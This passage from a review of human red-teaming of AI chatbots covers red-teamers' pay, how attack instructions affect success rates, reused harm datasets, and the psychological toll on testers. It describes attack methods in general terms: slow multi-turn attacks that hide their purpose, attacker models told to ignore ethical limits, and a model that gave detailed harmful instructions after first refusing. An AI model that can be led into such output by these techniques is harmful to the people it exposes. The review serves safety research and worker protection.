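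One template in the 2026 review comes from KAIST, a South Korean university. Researchers there recruited people with experience of stereotypes about the country's regional universities. Participants tried to make a chatbot repeat the stereotypes and then judged how harmful its replies were.

Such recruitment seems far from normal practice. Only eight of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had people evaluate any of the outputs. One hired crowdworkers, others used students or collaborators, and most gave no criterion for choosing raters. One described his raters as "well-educated", with a good understanding of English. Another practitioner, working abroad, was unsure whether to count prompts about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law differed in his home country. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that people often left "risk for whom" unanswered.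 A researcher who hasn't decided who might be harmed has no basis for choosing raters.

### What people are paid for

In their 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues found that red-teamers' pay ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for ten hours of work by security professionals. How pay depends on results may matter more than the amount.

Suppose two red-teamers each work for an hour. One gets harmful output three times and the other never does. The table shows what each would earn at $20 an hour, at $10 per success, and under a mix of both.

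| Result of the hour | $20 an hour | $10 per success | $20 an hour plus $5 per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three successes | $20 | $30 | $35 |
| No success | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| Cost to the developer | $40 | $30 | $55 |

Paying per success is cheapest for the developer because red-teamers bear the risk of finding nothing. Someone who fails may have worked just as hard as someone who succeeds, but on a better-defended part of the system. An hour of skilled but unsuccessful attempts is useful evidence that a safeguard works, and the developer pays nothing for it. If each success pays $10, a red-teamer who needs to earn $20 in an hour has to succeed twice, without knowing in advance whether that is possible.

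The scheme also rewards people for choosing easy targets. A familiar fault might yield three successes an hour, while a serious, unfamiliar one takes two hours to find. At $10 per success, the familiar fault brings in $30 an hour and the serious one $5. The developer would have to pay $60 for the serious fault to match the familiar one's hourly rate. With hourly pay, income doesn't depend on the target, so a red-teamer can follow an unpromising lead without losing money.

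Weidinger and colleagues warn that rewards for easily identified harms can lead red-teamers to concentrate on the same faults. They mention schemes that pay more for discoveries with a greater impact, which nobody had applied to human red-teaming of generative AI when they wrote. Software companies have long done something similar. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) explains that Google publishes a maximum reward for each type of bug, and its reviewers adjust the payment for things like how exploitable the bug is and how good the report is. An AI developer could likewise pay well for a new kind of fault and very little for the tenth variation on an old one. It would still have to decide how much to pay for each harm, and could easily set a low payment for one that affects a small group.

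The effect on exposure to distressing material is less obvious. At $10 per success, the first red-teamer in the example could reach $20 after about 40 minutes and stop. The second would have earned nothing after an hour and would have a strong reason to continue. Payment per success could therefore shorten the work for people who are good at it and lengthen it for everyone else. It also ties income directly to the amount of harmful output a person produces. Hourly pay also encourages people to continue, because each extra hour earns another $20, but the task designer can limit the hours and pay for breaks, which are unpaid under payment per success.

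Paying red-teamers per success also gives them a financial interest in what counts as a success. If Anthropic had paid its crowdworkers this way, it would have needed an independent rater for every claimed success and a way to settle disputes.

The usual objection to hourly pay is that people may not try very hard. This is a serious problem when a developer wants to cite a low attack success rate as evidence of safety, since bored red-teamers would produce the same figure as good safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes the red team's motivation in a hypothetical argument that a developer's safeguards are adequate. The imagined developer pays contractors a flat wage plus a bonus that rises with the risk they uncover, while entrants in a public bounty earn money only for forbidden requests they get the model to fulfil. The developer should also check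 that contractors have no other reason to hold back, since a firm hoping for its next contract might prefer not to embarrass the client.

STAR paid red-teamers for their time, in line with local living wages, so that they had no reason to rush. It also encouraged conversations of 10 to 15 turns. The average was 16.4 turns, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers usually stopped within four. Pay was only one of several differences between the two studies, but red-teamers on hourly pay were evidently willing to hold long conversations.

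Prizes make red-teamers' pay even less certain. If 100 people each spent 20 hours competing for a single $25,000 reward, the average would be $12.50 an hour, and 99 would get nothing. A prize can attract people with rare skills whom a developer would struggle to hire, and entrants may have other jobs, as many software bug hunters do. But prizes are a poor offer for people who depend on the income, so a campaign that relies on prizes will tend to lose these people and miss what they would have noticed.

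Scoring rules can influence entrants as money can. Feffer and colleagues describe competitions that scored entries partly on the number of conversation turns they took and gave no points to entries over a limit. Such a rule saves effort, but it discourages slow attacks in which entrants hide their purpose across a conversation. One practitioner in the 2026 interviews found that a model could refuse a direct request and then give detailed instructions after several turns.

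For most campaigns, the best compromise is to pay red-teamers a living hourly wage, plus a bonus for finding new kinds of fault. The bonus should be small enough that a person who finds nothing can still afford to stop, and someone other than the red-teamer should decide who gets it.

### What people are told to look for

Vague instructions let red-teamers find things the task designer hadn't thought of, but many will drift towards whatever is familiar or easy. Specific instructions can send them to neglected areas, but they may then look nowhere else.

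STAR generated a different set of instructions for each attempt. Each set had up to five items: the rule to break, how aggressively to attack, the kind of use to imitate, a topic and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. Software filled in most of these at random, but red-teamers chose the topic themselves and had to commit to it before starting. Weidinger and colleagues found that the resulting attacks were spread widely over the intended area, with little clustering, at no extra cost. However, no combination of the five items would have led a red-teamer to a harm missing from the safety policy.

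Feffer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on software. They found that instructions vary in thirteen ways, including length, examples, definitions of harm, required expertise, time limits and incentives. Instructions for people usually begin with the goal and often state what not to do. Instructions for models acting as attackers tend to assign a role, such as an expert red-teamer, and commonly tell the model to ignore ethical limits. Two exercises described as testing the same system for the same harm may therefore have very little in common.

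The researchers then tested how much some of these differences matter. They took five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute had written for people. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same model generated 100 attacks for each version, and the researchers ran each attack against five target models, for 22,500 attempts in all. Removing failed responses left 20,812. Another model scored these from 1 to 10, and six or more counted as a success.

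All the attackers were models, and no human red-teamers took part.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate | How the feature varied |
|---|---|---|
| With examples / without | 0.217 / 0.144 | Observed |
| With a definition of harm / without | 0.151 / 0.187 | Observed |
| Short / medium / long | 0.180 / 0.149 / 0.192 | Observed |
| Broad harm / narrower harm / narrower harm with a specific case | 0.183 / 0.161 / 0.173 | Assigned |

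The figures for examples and definitions come from very few texts, which limits their value as practical advice. Only the Anthropic and AI Security Institute instructions included examples, and only those from Meta and the AI Security Institute defined harm. Each comparison is therefore between two original texts and three others, and the five also differed in length, purpose and tone. Feffer and colleagues did not assign examples or definitions at random, and they acknowledge that something else about the texts could explain the results. They found the same patterns when they repeated the work with a more capable commercial model, but they used the same five texts, so the repeat does not rule out other explanations.

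The effects have not been tested in people. Feffer and colleagues suggest that examples gave the attacking model a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition of harm may have triggered a safety refusal. People may well imitate examples too, but reading a definition of hate speech is unlikely to make them refuse the task and may help them recognise hate speech. Dropping definitions because of this experiment would probably make ratings less consistent, and the benefit has been seen only in AI models.

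A higher success rate also isn't always a better result. If examples lead red-teamers to repeat one kind of attack, they will succeed more often but find a narrower range of faults. Broad descriptions of harm may have done well partly because they let attackers settle for milder harms, which the success rate counts the same as severe ones. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded at a rate of 0.139, compared with 0.053 when the instructions named a specific lethal danger. The researchers attribute the drop to stronger safeguards around severe harms.

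The kind of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as the choice of target model, at about 1.31. Even the full statistical model, which included the differences between targets, explained only about 10% of the variation in outcomes. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an attack success rate reported without its instructions is "uninterpretable". That is slightly too strong, but comparing two such rates does require seeing both sets of instructions. The researchers recommend describing the instructions along the thirteen dimensions when publishing the exact wording would help attackers.

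Testing this on people would not be difficult. A researcher could randomly give red-teamers instructions with or without examples, and with or without a definition, while keeping the pay, time and target the same. The study should measure how many different faults each group found as well as how often it succeeded. Until someone runs this experiment, a sensible campaign would reserve some hours for assigned targets and leave the rest open.

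### Definitions that come with a dataset

Researchers often test for harms that an earlier team chose. Of the 22 practitioners in the 2026 interviews, ten reused existing collections of harmful prompts and often adopted their definitions of harm too. Some chose a collection because earlier papers had used it, which made their results comparable. They rarely questioned the categories, so a gap in the original collection would carry over into each new study.

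The collections also contain less variety than their size suggests. One practitioner found that a set of more than 100 harmful actions mostly reworded the same few. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a widely used benchmark because he disagreed with their labels. A third worked mainly with requests for illegal advice, which he considered more serious than fake news about celebrities. Both choices are reasonable, but each changes what the final success rate measures, and readers who see only that rate won't know about them.

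Practitioners who built their own datasets had to make such choices openly. One team asked people about social stigmas, read the literature, and kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Another practitioner fixed 22 categories of risk before his sessions began, while one who studied real conversations sorted them into six types afterwards. Categories fixed in advance are easier to compare across models, while those drawn from the conversations depend more on the sorter's judgement but can capture harms nobody expected.

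Twenty of the 22 participants saw red-teaming mainly as a search for prompts that work, and 19 studied only single exchanges. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming, although one said that professionals were needed to judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Most participants were academics, including 15 doctoral students, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part. Large developers may do better, but Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that their red-teaming is often confidential.

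## How red-teaming affects the people who do it

To find a model's faults, red-teamers have to get it to produce the harmful output they hope to prevent. They ask for hateful, violent or sexual material, often while pretending to be someone who wants it, and then read the result closely enough to rate it. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how this work affects people. There is more evidence on content moderators, who decide what may stay on social media and similar services, but how well it applies to red-teamers depends on how similar the two jobs are.

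### Acting a part

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes red-teaming as "interactional labor", in which a person helps to create distressing material by playing a role, rather than only viewing it. A red-teamer imagines a malicious user, plays that person in a conversation with the model, records what harm the reply could do, and starts again. To test for racist output, someone may have to learn the coded language of white supremacists and write in it, whereas a content moderator only has to recognise that language to remove it.

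Pendse and colleagues argue that playing a harmful role brings its own risks. One is moral injury, lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is wrong. They also cite a theory that people become distressed when they seem to differ from the person they think they ought to be. A red-teamer who has spent a morning writing convincing racist messages has done something they would normally condemn, and may be disturbed that they were good at it.

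Moral injury among red-teamers does not by itself show that eliciting harmful material is worse than viewing it, because the definition of moral injury includes witnessing, and content moderators report it too. Showing a difference would require comparing people who elicited the material with people who only read it.

Most of the evidence for a difference comes by analogy from other groups. According to research that Pendse and colleagues review, US veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), even after researchers adjusted for their exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have PTSD symptoms, intrusive thoughts, and higher rates of depression and anxiety. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, participants gave electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. They showed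 physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. When she communicated only by text, the stress was weaker but still measurable.

The research on veterans best separates the effects of doing harm from those of seeing it, but those veterans had killed people. The virtual-reality experiment is closer to red-teaming because everyone knew that nobody was being hurt. However, it measured stress during the experiment rather than lasting guilt, and its participants had a victim in front of them. In red-teaming, the chatbot is more like an accomplice, and the possible victims are people the work may protect, which gives red-teamers a reason to think well of what they do.

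When Pendse and colleagues wrote, there was little direct evidence of red-teaming's effects on the people who do it. They quote Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who described their own red-teaming in the *Boston Globe* in 2024 and said that it "takes a deep emotional toll". They also take a list of symptoms, including poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger, from *AURA*, a study of content workers by Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024). But *AURA* also covered moderators and data labellers, and it reports most of these symptoms for the whole group. Only nine of its 67 survey respondents did any red-teaming, and five of those nine also did other content work.

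The AURA interviews give some support to the idea that making a model produce harmful output affects red-teamers, beyond the effect of reading it. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce harmful output. One red-teamer liked working from a prepared list of prompts because they could think "okay, I didn't come up with this", which suggests that reading the output wasn't the whole problem.

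When 14 other content workers later reviewed eleven challenges the researchers had identified, moral injury was among the three they agreed with least. But only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, so their responses are weak evidence about red-teamers.

Automated red-teaming could help separate the two effects, because software writes the attacks and people only read the results. Feffer and colleagues still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the output of their experiment on instructions. They warn that such reviewers "face similar exposure as manual red-teamers". But if Pendse and colleagues are right about acting, these reviewers should be less affected than people who elicited the same material themselves.

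### Attacking a stereotype about oneself

In a KAIST study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the mental state of 20 red-teamers before and after a session on stereotypes about South Korea's regional universities. The participants were students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans look down on these universities, and the prejudice affects people's chances in hiring and even marriage.

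The researchers advertised on two online forums, warning that the study might include offensive content about participants' education, and 117 people expressed interest. Applicants described their experience of the stereotype and completed a questionnaire on PTSD symptoms. The researchers turned away seven people who reported any sign of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or being constantly on guard, and gave them information about counselling.

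Each participant received $38 for a video session of two to two and a half hours. After a 20-minute introduction to AI bias and red-teaming, they had 45 minutes to make a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, express the stereotype. They could adapt templates the researchers supplied. They rated the harm in each reply and explained their ratings. They then took a break of at least five minutes, which included a guided breathing exercise, before an interview and debriefing.

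Kim and colleagues planned the safeguards with a certified counselling psychologist. Researchers with training in counselling psychology watched for distress and could end the session. Participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay, and they could ask for free counselling for a week afterwards. One person stopped ten minutes early. The 20 participants made 82 attempts in total, judged 52 of them successful, and rated the effort at 8.4 out of 10 on average.

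The participants filled in the same psychological scales just before and just after the task.

| Measure | Change after 45 minutes | Effect size (d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Negative affect (unpleasant emotions) | Rose | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Stigma consciousness (expecting others to judge one by the stereotype) | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem (how one values one's group and one's place in it) | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
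| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | – | 0.241 |
| Positive affect (pleasant emotions) | No significant change | – | 0.708 |

Here d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, so it measures how consistent a change was rather than how many points a score moved. If the changes were normally distributed, a d of 1.08 would mean that about six in seven participants were more distressed after the task than before it. On the same assumption, about two-thirds would have had lower collective self-esteem afterward.

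The rises in distress and negative affect are hard to dismiss as chance, even in a group of 20. The evidence for a fall in collective self-esteem is much weaker. That result barely reached statistical significance, and with six main scales, there was a fair chance that at least one would do so by luck. Individual self-esteem showed no significant change, but the published statistics imply that it fell slightly, with a d of about 0.27, and a study this small would usually miss a real effect of that size.

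Kim and colleagues' interviews suggest why the task hurt. Many participants took the chatbot's replies as public opinion rather than one model's output, because the model had learned from what people write. One said, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Participants had mixed feelings about succeeding. One found the replies hurtful but was proud of having completed an attack, while another was angry that she had succeeded so well. A third, whose attacks failed, felt ashamed of repeatedly trying to get the chatbot to agree that he was inferior.

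Much of this distress came from being the target of the stereotype, which a red-teamer from outside the group would not have felt in the same way. There were also signs of the guilt that Pendse and colleagues predict. One participant hesitated to write prompts that went against her values, and felt guilty about presenting other people's experiences of discrimination as her own. But none of the scales was designed to measure moral injury, so the study can't show how much of the distress came from playing a role.

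Five of the 20 participants had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that the future might not turn out well. Two of the five felt for a time that their group identity had overshadowed them as individuals and put personal achievement out of reach.

Yet 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. Most looked back on the session positively and were willing to take part again. They described a sense of agency that came from discovering they could expose a system they normally relied on and from helping to protect others. The team that ran the session also conducted the interviews, so some of these answers may have been partly polite, but politeness alone would have given participants little reason to ask for more time. A red-teamer's wish to continue is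 therefore poor evidence that the work isn't upsetting them.

#### No control group and no long follow-up

Kim and colleagues had no control group, so they can't tell which part of the session caused the changes. Forty-five minutes of demanding work under observation might raise distress whatever the topic. Answering questions about prejudice can make people more conscious of it, and participants answered the same questions twice. Reading the replies without eliciting them might have been just as upsetting.

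At least two comparison groups would help. One would do an equally difficult but harmless task with a chatbot. The other would only read conversations from the first study, so any extra distress among the red-teamers could reasonably be attributed to writing the attacks. Recruiting red-teamers from outside the stigmatised group would show how much worse the task is for members of that group.

Participants completed the second set of scales before the break and the debriefing, so the scores don't show how they felt when they left or whether the safeguards helped. Nobody reported lasting distress in the week when counselling was available, but people who feel bad don't always ask for help. The distress may have passed by evening, or it may have returned later, such as when someone asked which university they had attended.

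Kim and colleagues suspect that repeated sessions could be far more damaging. That is plausible, particularly for people whose view of their own group has worsened, but people can also get used to such material. A single session cannot distinguish between these two effects.

The changes in participants may also have affected their ratings. Some began to wonder whether the discriminatory statements were accurate, and many made themselves classify arguments based on data as safe despite their discomfort. A red-teamer who has started to believe a stereotype is less likely to report it as a fault, so protecting participants may also make the findings more reliable.

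### Red-teaming as a job

People who red-team for a living can't always choose the topic or stop when they have had enough. Zhang and colleagues ran the AURA survey and 22 interviews between June and August 2023, and seven of the interviewees did red-teaming. One described generating and testing material on child endangerment, violence and racism, and reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people wrote there. Another warned against always assigning people to test for abuse of their own group, because repeated exposure could have "a long-term effect on you". The Korean results make that warning more credible.

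Red-teamers spent fewer hours on such material than other content workers, with a median of 15 hours a week in stretches of about an hour and a half. Of all 67 respondents, 61% spent 30 to 40 hours a week on it. Across the whole group, more weekly exposure and longer unbroken stretches correlated moderately with worse sleep (0.36 and 0.43), and average sleep quality was between "fair" and "good". Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, although some of the interviews suggest more severe effects. A few people can be badly affected even when the average effect is mild. One survey respondent could no longer watch programmes or listen to podcasts involving violence or crimes against children.

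Some workers said they had become hardened, and one interviewee said that this could cloud their judgement of the content. A red-teamer who no longer finds anything shocking may give lower harm ratings, which a developer could mistake for an improvement in the model.

Organisations also decide who gets the worst work. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. An e-commerce red-teamer described a very large external team hired only to review harmful content for compliance. Most companies offered no formal psychological support. One interviewee at an outsourcing firm said that "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Some red-teamers also felt guilty that they were adding to one another's suffering, which contributed to the strain.

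Junior staff often did the attacking while senior staff defended the system. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and in another, four part-time interns made up the whole red team. Red-teamers with so little authority may find it hard to refuse a topic. At two outsourcing firms, managers wanted the defending team to win, and at one they ordered the red team to halt attacks that had exposed a serious flaw. Being told to stop could add to the risk of moral injury, which can come from failing to prevent harm, although Ren and colleagues did not measure this.

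A worker's sex also influenced assignments in at least one company. The e-commerce red-teamer, one of only two women in the study, said men had once done most of the testing for AI-generated pornography. A senior male colleague, who had introduced her to the company and resigned before she started, told her that such material could affect his sex life, and a manager said the work harmed men's health. Managers then moved women into the job, apparently because they considered women more stable and less likely to quit. By this account, the company responded to evidence of harm by giving the work to different people without making it safer. The account is detailed, but it comes mainly from one person and can't show how common the practice is.

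### The evidence from content moderators

Interviews with only people who do the same job can't show whether they are in worse health than anyone else. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 content moderators in the Seattle area with 26 data labellers and technical support workers who didn't expect to see distressing material. The groups were similar in age, education, income and working hours. Participants completed questionnaires, and clinically trained interviewers assessed them for psychiatric disorders.

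| Measure | Moderators (19) | Comparison group (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Above the questionnaire threshold for probable PTSD | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 5.3% | 0% |
| Above the questionnaire threshold for depression | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 15.8% | 0% |
| Past major depression, by interview | 57.9% | 26.9% |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms, such as headaches | 89.5% | 50.0% |
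| Hazardous drinking | 10.5% | 38.5% |

The study's most noticed result is a difference in interviewer-rated PTSD severity (d = 1.50). This figure compares two groups, so it isn't comparable with the Korean figures, which compare people with themselves. Although the difference is large, the moderators' scores were low. Those with a qualifying trauma averaged 5.6 out of 80, and only one moderator met the criteria for current PTSD.

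The rating method contributed to the gap. Interviewers scored PTSD symptoms only in people whose experiences met the formal definition of trauma, which includes repeated exposure to graphic details at work. All 19 moderators qualified, but only one of the 26 comparison workers did. That person scored 1, and the group's average of 0.04 implies that the other 25 were counted as zero. Many more comparison workers reported a trauma on the questionnaire than qualified in the interviews, and the two groups' questionnaire scores for PTSD did not differ significantly.

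The evidence on depression is more troubling, though it rests on few people. Three moderators had a current mood disorder and none of the comparison workers did. Gauthier and colleagues report a relative risk of 8.22, but one or two different diagnoses would change it greatly. More than half the moderators had suffered major depression at some point, possibly before they took the job. Three months later, the groups no longer differed on depression, but they still differed in interviewer-rated PTSD severity.

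Gauthier and colleagues also surveyed 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26% scored above the threshold for probable PTSD, 49% for depression and 69% for physical symptoms. These rates are high, but the survey had no comparison group, and scoring above a questionnaire's threshold is not a diagnosis. In the Seattle group, for example, 42% of moderators scored above the threshold for depression, far more than the interviewers diagnosed with a current mood disorder.

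The researchers did not assess people in either sample before they became moderators, so they can't say that the job caused the problems. Some of the data also date from the later phases of the pandemic. But customer support is stressful too, so the comparison may understate the effect of moderation. Neither sample included people who had already left because of the work, so the results could miss some of the harm.

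The most useful finding for red-teamers may be that time spent each day on distressing content did not predict PTSD or depression in either sample. But most participants saw such content for about four hours a day or less, so this doesn't show that eight hours would be safe. Negative thoughts, stress and habits of avoidance were fairly consistent predictors. Moderators who had a lower opinion of their workplace's culture also had more symptoms of depression, though depressed people may judge their workplace more harshly.

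### Why some red-teamers enjoy it

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much happier experience among their crowdworkers in 2022. They had asked specialists in online safety how to protect the workers, and they surveyed the workers about their well-being. They concluded that the red-teamers enjoyed the task, felt motivated by a mission to make AI less harmful and "did not experience significant negative emotions".

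Enjoyment is consistent with the Korean results, in which participants also felt proud and wanted to continue. Their negative emotions rose while their positive ones held steady, so a survey that measured only whether people liked the task would have missed the increase. The absence of significant negative emotions is harder to explain this way.

Selection probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic's workers decided after each set of five conversations whether to do another, so people who disliked the work could leave after one set. Most of the attacks came from a small group who could evidently tolerate the work. The researchers in Korea excluded the seven applicants who seemed most at risk, but participants' distress still rose sharply. Screening people before a session is evidently no substitute for letting them discover their limits and leave.

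Total time on the task doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic's 50 busiest workers averaged more than 600 attacks each. Those would take about 60 hours at two sets an hour, the slowest pace Ganguli and colleagues mention, compared with 45 minutes in Korea. But Anthropic's workers could spread their hours out as they liked, and the AURA results suggest that long unbroken stretches may be more harmful than a high weekly total.

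The content itself is a better explanation. Anthropic's workers could avoid topics that upset them, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants had only one topic, a prejudice against themselves. Participants who were more satisfied with their university had a smaller rise in distress, which fits this explanation, although a correlation among 20 people is weak evidence. Some of the professionals in the AURA interviews dealt with child abuse and extreme violence, including images. Getting a chatbot to tell rude jokes and testing it for child abuse material are both red-teaming, but there is no reason to expect them to affect workers in the same way.

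Employment terms probably also matter. The researchers estimated that Anthropic's crowdworkers earned at least the California minimum wage. Those who left lost only future tasks, whereas an intern or contractor who refuses an assignment may lose their job. Access to support may also depend on employment terms. One AURA interviewee said that the company's well-being sessions were "not for vendors", meaning staff from outside suppliers.

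The studies differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show which matters most. Choice of topic and freedom to leave seem the most likely explanations for Anthropic's good result, and both can disappear when red-teaming becomes a regular job. A company that assigns fixed topics therefore shouldn't cite the 2022 survey as evidence that its staff will be fine.

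## Protecting red-teamers before, during and after a session

Participants' distress rose in the Korean study despite Kim and colleagues' precautions. The researchers didn't compare the safeguards with each other or with none, so they can't tell which helped or how participants would have felt without them. They note that such hands-on arrangements were feasible mainly because the study was small.

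Pendse and colleagues looked for methods in acting, therapy, conflict photography and content moderation, four professions that resemble parts of red-teaming. They mostly cite practitioners' guidance and offer the methods as proposals, not tested treatments. There is also no agreed standard. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) describes a conference workshop that set out to find principles for "effective, humane red teaming".

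### Before the first session

Before recruiting anyone, the research lead can grade each topic by how distressing it is likely to be. Three grades are enough for most tests. Wrong everyday advice might be grade 1, hate speech grade 2, and self-harm or graphic violence grade 3. The grade determines how long people work on the topic and how often someone checks on them. Grading topics this way is not among the practices that Pendse and colleagues take from four professions, and apparently nobody has tested it in red-teaming.

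A lead who grades by intuition could misjudge what upsets people, so a few testers should grade sample conversations too. Given the Korean results, a topic should count as one grade higher for anyone it targets. Tests with audio should also count as one grade higher, because content moderators have reported that sound makes material much harder to bear.

Pendse and colleagues don't include screening among the methods they borrow, but Kim and colleagues used it. Their study can't show that screening prevented harm, because the seven people they excluded never did the task. One red-teamer interviewed by Zhang and colleagues suggested asking new workers what they are comfortable with and offering them other assignments. This seems better than a single pass mark, since someone who shouldn't test for self-harm may still be able to test for fraud.

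Pendse and colleagues draw on the practices of conflict photographers for training red-teamers. Before looking at distressing material, photographers talk to someone who has seen similar images, ask which details tend to affect people most, and picture themselves coping. They also write down their usual signs of stress, such as drinking more, crying easily, doubting the point of the work or feeling sick. The advice comes from guides for journalists and has not been trialled with red-teamers.

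Red-teamers also need to understand the model. Many of Kim and colleagues' participants thought the chatbot's insults reflected society's opinion, despite an introduction to AI bias. The researchers recommend teaching people how models come to make confident, unfounded claims and where the prejudice comes from, with reminders during and after the task. They also suggest counting a safe reply as a success, so that participants can succeed without drawing out an insult. Paying for safe replies would be a mistake, though, because it would reward weak attacks.

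### During the work

Conflict photographers compare distressing images to radiation, where the harm depends on the dose. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers monitor themselves and cut their exposure when they notice warning signs. Content moderators shrink images and mute the sound. Kim and colleagues cite research on image moderation in which greyscale reduced the burden without harming people's judgement, while heavy blurring made it harder to assess risk. These methods don't help much with text, so time limits are the main protection for people working with it. Time limits also require a schedule that allows for delays. One red-teamer interviewed by Zhang and colleagues said that the team allowed only a certain number of sessions a week, but "we're always overbooked".

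The idea of rotation comes from therapy and social work, where managers can vary each person's caseload to prevent compassion fatigue, a loss of sympathy caused by the job. Pendse and colleagues cite this as a recommendation from research on social workers, but cite no trial of rotation itself. Rotation could help red-teamers in the same way if they don't just move from one grade 3 topic to another.

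None of the four professions offers a model for the right to refuse a topic. The right is useful only if people can refuse without giving a reason or losing paid hours. The lead also has to decide what happens to the refused work. In one red team that Ren and colleagues described, managers moved pornography testing from men to women. A fairer rule is to do less testing on a refused topic, unless someone else freely volunteers.

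During a session, red-teamers can rate their distress from 0 to 100. Kim and colleagues used this scale before and after the task and relied on observers during it. Among the professions, the closest equivalent to self-rating is the photographers' self-monitoring. Ratings every 15 minutes would show when distress rises, but people may understate it if they expect a high rating to lose them work. The ratings should therefore go to someone who has no say over their future contracts.

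A stopping rule sets in advance the rating at which a session ends. Conflict photographers instead decide for themselves, limiting their exposure when they notice warning signs. A fixed rule is safer for red-teamers, because most of the Korean participants were willing to take part again even though their distress had risen. Nobody seems to have tested a particular cut-off in red-teaming.

### Stepping out of the role

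Actors have the most developed methods for leaving a part behind. Pendse and colleagues describe performers who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees and began to notice similar symptoms in their own lives. To prevent this, actors "de-role" by reminding themselves who they are apart from the character. Some think of the character as a separate person. Actors also debrief by discussing with others how the part felt, preferably in a different room from the performance.

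A red-teamer working from home could use a separate user name and chat application for the attacks, log out at the end, and talk to colleagues somewhere else. These habits take little effort, but the support for them comes from actors and acting teachers.

Red-teamers can also put some distance between themselves and harmful content by writing as an invented person. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) asked 11 industry practitioners to write personas, short descriptions of a user, which software then used to rewrite hostile prompts. Ten wrote at least one persona about themselves. Participants were more reluctant to escalate harmful content when writing in the first person than when they invented someone else. One said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back."

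This fits the actors' advice, but Deng and colleagues did not measure well-being. Participants chose which kind of persona to write, so the comparison between first and third person wasn't controlled. Everyone also used the persona tool last, after two other exercises, so it can't be fairly compared with ordinary red-teaming. And a red-teamer who feels free to push further may read more harmful output.

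Distance may also make the attacks less realistic. One participant thought most of the rewritten prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than members speaking. This is a serious drawback when testing how a model treats ordinary users, but it matters less when the imagined attacker is an outsider.

### Support from colleagues and counsellors

There is better evidence for peer support than for most other safeguards, though it comes from content moderators. In one study that Pendse and colleagues cite, moderators who talked to coworkers were less distressed, and so were those with access to mental health services. Using the services was not significantly associated with lower distress, but the most distressed moderators may be the most likely to seek help, which could hide a benefit.

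Some moderators also avoided counsellors because they feared upsetting them with descriptions of the material, and others because they feared that their employer would find out what they said. Pendse and colleagues therefore recommend support staff who are clearly separate from the company, and paid peer advocates who have done similar work. They also suggest employing people who know red-teaming culture to look out for colleagues in difficulty, as some news organisations do for journalists.

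All 67 content workers in Zhang and colleagues' survey said they had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it. In the interviews, one red-teamer found group therapy helpful because others were having similar experiences. A content worker found individual sessions a waste because they were limited to problems from work. A useful service would let people talk about whatever is troubling them.

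Care is easiest to forget after the contract ends. Kim and colleagues recommend longer follow-up than the week they offered, because reactions can come later. Companies sometimes give employees a mental health programme, but consistent support can be infeasible when red-teamers work across organisations and countries, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024). Pendse and colleagues suggest a professional body modelled on the US actors' union, whose members qualify for health insurance by earning about $27,540 or working more than 106 days. Such a body could cover people between contracts, but someone hired for two weeks of testing would probably not qualify, so the developer has to set aside money for later care on short projects.

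### An illustrative plan for ten testers

The following plan is illustrative and has not been tested. Ten people test a text-only chatbot over ten working days, excluding child abuse material. Each person does two 45-minute sessions a day, or 7.5 hours a week. That is half the median for the red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey, but the median hours people worked don't show how many hours are safe.

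| Topic | Grade | Hours per tester | Hours for all ten | Distress ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong everyday advice | 1 | 6 | 60 | Start and end |
| Fraud and invasion of privacy | 1 | 3 | 30 | Start and end |
| Harassment and hate speech | 2 | 3 | 30 | Start, then every 15 minutes |
| Self-harm and graphic violence | 3 | 3 | 30 | Start, then every 15 minutes, and the next morning |
| Total | | 15 | 150 | |

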